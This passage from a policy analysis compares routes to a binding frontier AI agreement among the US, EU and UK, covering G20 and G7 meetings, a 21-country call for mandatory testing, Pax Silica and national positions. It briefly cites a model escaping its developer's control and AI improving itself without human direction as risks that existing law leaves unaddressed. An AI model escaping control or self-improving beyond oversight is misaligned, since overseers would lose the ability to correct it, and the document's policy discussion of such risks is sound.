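The wording leaves more room for a treaty than its tone suggests. Joining a treaty voluntarily is an exercise of sovereignty, and a model that can escape its developer's control is a good example of something existing law does not cover. Ministers also encouraged work on the science of measuring AI and saw promise in using AI to reduce duplicate testing between trading partners. Officials who wanted their governments to recognise one another's frontier AI tests could cite both passages.

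The United States apparently wanted more than the principles contain. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* reported that the US would press G20 members to create no new bodies to oversee AI. The published text does not advise against such bodies, although The Star says it does.

The G20's consensus procedure is a bigger problem than the September text, because it lets the United States keep any sentence it dislikes out of the Compact. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said in July that Washington had hollowed out this year's agenda. At Chapel Hill, China's vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, supported the UN as the main channel for AI standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026).

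### The G7 after Évian

The G7 is smaller and includes all three parties to the proposed treaty. At its summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, leaders had lunch with about a dozen technology executives. According to The Next Web, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules, and the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead one. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on access to frontier models, on countering cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and on a chip trade that excluded China.

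At the same lunch, Sam Altman argued for his international standards forum, which his colleague Chris Lehane described as a place for democracies to work together under American leadership. In Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*, Lehane presents common standards as a way for countries to keep their access to frontier models. The United States would give Europe access and gain partners that follow its standards. Five days before the lunch, Washington had cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the other leaders knew what losing access would mean.

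The lunch produced no binding commitment. The summit's nine declarations included one on protecting children online, and leaders discussed sharing information about AI incidents. Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders' texts did not mention the reporting system for the G7's voluntary code of conduct, which ministers had updated in May.

The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027. If President Trump wanted an American-led standards club, he could put it at the top of the agenda and host the founding meeting. Without his support, the other six members could do little through the G7 until Britain takes over the presidency in 2028.

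### The call by 21 countries

On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a statement in which leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release and assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. It is the strongest statement so far from a group of governments, and appears to be the Finnish-led declaration that Britain had declined to join. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Singapore among the supporters.

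The signatories also want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI passed agreed levels of capability. Such a body would go well beyond the Manchester guardrails, which mention neither an international organisation nor checks on governments.

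Developers in the United States and China build nearly all the leading models, and neither country signed the call. The UK, France, Japan and India did not sign either. The signatories' main asset is the European market, and the EU already requires much of what they ask for.

Signing the call also committed governments to little. The EU, Germany, Canada and Australia, all members of the G20, supported the light-touch principles of 2 September and, 20 days later, the call for mandatory tests. A diplomat could reconcile the two texts, but a government that expected to have to carry out both would probably have objected to one.

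The natural place to propose the new body is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Tanner and colleagues describe its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members alongside companies, researchers and civil society. But the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session. In consultations before the first session, governments were the only group to rank help for countries with less AI capacity above safety. The UN's scientific panel has made no policy recommendations, to protect its neutrality. A body with verification powers would therefore need a new decision by UN members and probably a treaty, and the United States has shown no interest in either.

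### How quickly the EU signed Pax Silica

The US State Department launched the Pax Silica initiative in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and other materials for AI. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reported that member states' ambassadors were expected to approve EU participation on 3 June 2026 and ministers on 8 June. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) reported that the Commission signed on 25 June. This last stage of approval and signing took about three weeks, compared with 20 months for ratifying the Framework Convention.

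Agreement on the declaration was quick because it is "not legally binding" and leaves the EU free to regulate as it likes. The European Parliament did not have to consent, and no law had to change. Even so, France and some other governments first demanded assurances about the Council's role, and some feared that Washington would use the initiative to divide the member states. They would have much more to argue about in a treaty that set duties for developers.

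The EU signed Pax Silica while the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was still in force. Before signing, the Commission had planned to seek confirmation that Europe could buy advanced chips without export restrictions. A partner that wants secure access to models or chips needs a promise it can enforce, and Pax Silica contains none. It could still be useful in a wider deal, because Britain also takes part and the Netherlands, home of ASML, joined in June. Europe could offer more help with supply chains under Pax Silica in return for binding rules on access in another agreement.

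### What the governments want

The Trump administration prefers American leadership and voluntary rules. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told ministers at Chapel Hill that "we want more growth and innovation around the world". But Trump said at Évian that "we have to be careful with" AI, and Axios noted that recent models had changed the administration's hands-off tone. Since then the White House has set deadlines for the companies in its accord and taken steps towards a hotline with Beijing.

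But the president has also dismissed warnings that AI threatens human existence as a "HOAX" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*) and told the UN that he would resist attempts to rein in advanced AI. The administration seems willing to restrain American developers itself, as it did in June, but unwilling to let foreigners do so. It would therefore be more likely to accept a treaty under which American officials test American companies than one that gave the job to an international body.

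Congress has no settled position. Some members of both parties want international cooperation, but Todd Young's coalitions on technical standards are very different from the Cold War-style agreements Greg Casar wants. European and British diplomats would do well to speak to the sponsors of AI bills before the new Congress meets in January, because a clause allowing international agreements is easier to add to a new bill than to an enacted law.

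The European Commission supports mandatory testing and has the legal power to require it. After the Chapel Hill meeting, its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said governments should prepare together for the risks of AI, but admitted that "it's not easy to agree among so many different countries", The Star reports. In Geneva, the EU warned against a race to the bottom. Its conditions for joining Pax Silica show that it also wants to keep control of its own rules, so it would probably accept common minimum tests more readily than a limit on what it can require under the AI Act.

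Among the largest member states, Germany and Spain have publicly backed mandatory tests. France has been more cautious about American leadership and the September call. At Évian it seated the head of Mistral, its leading developer, alongside American rivals. French voters will choose a new president in April 2027, so France's position could change during any negotiations. France could not block an EU-only agreement alone, because blocking one normally takes at least four governments in the Council.

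The British government has moved furthest. Burnham said in September that warnings from people who know the technology had made him think again, but that he did not want to be a "doom-monger". That month he also argued that governments, not companies, should make the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). By 30 November he was warning of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction.

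Enikos reports that Burnham at first needed persuading to appoint a separate AI minister to the cabinet. He said he was amazed at how much more serious the issue had become in his four months in office. Some colleagues who knew more about technology mocked the remark in private messages. Their impatience is understandable, but a prime minister who has recently changed his mind may be better at persuading other leaders to do the same.

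Britain's caution about joining others' initiatives predates this government. In February 2025, Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. The Carnegie Endowment points out that Britain does not know whether, or on what terms, it will have access to the most advanced American and Chinese systems. This uncertainty gives Britain reason to stay close to Washington and to want a written promise of access.

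### Three routes compared

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom could start with a G7 club, agree a global compact and make it binding later, or sign bilateral agreements that use the same technical rules. Precedents give a rough idea of how long each option would take.

| | G7 club | Global compact, binding later | Linked bilateral agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | First standards possible in 2028 | Compact in November 2027; treaty binds the EU in about 2031 | UK–EU agreement possible in 2028; American agreements around the end of 2029 |
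| Legal force | None without a further treaty | None until the later treaty | Binding once in force |
| Coverage | Most leading developers outside China | Potentially all leading developers | The three jurisdictions at first |
| Dependence on Washington | Very high | High, because the G20 needs consensus | Low for the UK and the EU; total for the other two pairs |

**A G7 club.** The best argument for this route is the Financial Action Task Force, which published its first forty recommendations against money laundering nine months after the G7 set it up. Countries change their laws to stay off its blacklist, even though the recommendations are not a treaty. A frontier AI club could begin with the governments that matter most and offer access to American models to countries that meet its standards. If it started at the 2027 G7 summit and worked as fast, it would have its first standards in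 2028.

But a blacklist works best against small countries that need the members' banks, and the other G7 members could not expect to change American behaviour much by blacklisting the United States. The United States hosts most of the developers and would also control access to their models, so it could demand that others follow the rules while exempting itself. The EU is unlikely to accept this without a binding American commitment, which the G7 cannot provide.

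**A global compact** could bring in China, which would weaken the main American objection to stricter rules. Voluntary texts can also become law quickly after a shock. Experts drafted the nuclear notification convention quickly after Chernobyl, partly because they could build on reporting guidelines the IAEA had published in 1985. The Manchester Compact could serve as a similar starting point after a serious AI accident, provided it contained specific duties.

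Without a shock, voluntary commitments are slow to become binding, and the United States may not take part. In 2013 the G20 backed a plan against corporate tax avoidance, which led to a treaty that took effect in 2018. American officials joined the talks, but the United States never signed. Talks on the Framework Convention took two years, and the EU needed another 20 months to ratify it. If treaty talks began straight after the Manchester summit and both steps took as long again, the duties would bind the EU in July 2031. The need for consensus among the G20 could also weaken the duties so much that the three governments would gain little from making them binding.

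The three could negotiate **linked bilateral agreements**, as the United States did with the EU and Britain on insurance. Each pair could move at its own pace, so a dispute over the EU's digital rules need not delay an agreement between the United States and Britain. Britain and the EU could also start without the United States. In 2020 they negotiated a far broader trade agreement in ten months, although they had a fixed deadline and began with almost identical laws. The American agreements would take longer. If Congress granted the necessary power by the end of 2027 and talks went as fast as those on insurance, which took 22 months from notice to signature, the United States would sign around the end of 2029.

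A global statement can help produce bilateral agreements. In April 2009 the G20 threatened sanctions against tax havens that would not share bank information, and by the end of the year the havens had signed more than 300 bilateral agreements. But the economists Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman found that tax evaders moved their deposits to havens that had no agreement with their home country instead of bringing the money home. An AI developer could similarly move training or internal research to a country outside the agreements, although it could not move its European customers.

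Separate agreements between each pair of parties also become harder to manage as more countries join. Three parties need three agreements, five need ten, and the ten members of the international network of testing institutes would need 45. If each pair updated its own tests, Northlight might soon face three versions of the same cyberattack test. All the agreements should therefore refer to a single annex, which the three testing bodies would update together. Other countries could later join a common treaty based on that annex.

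An agreement between Britain and the EU would be the easiest to begin, though Britain would first need to pass its frontier AI law. The agreement could combine UK AISI's testing skill with the Commission's power to demand access, and would cover models sold in a market of about 520 million people. It would not cover models that American companies use only internally in the United States, and the US government might treat it as a joint attack on American firms. Britain and the EU could reduce that risk by inviting CAISI to comment on the tests from the start and by letting the United States join on equal terms.
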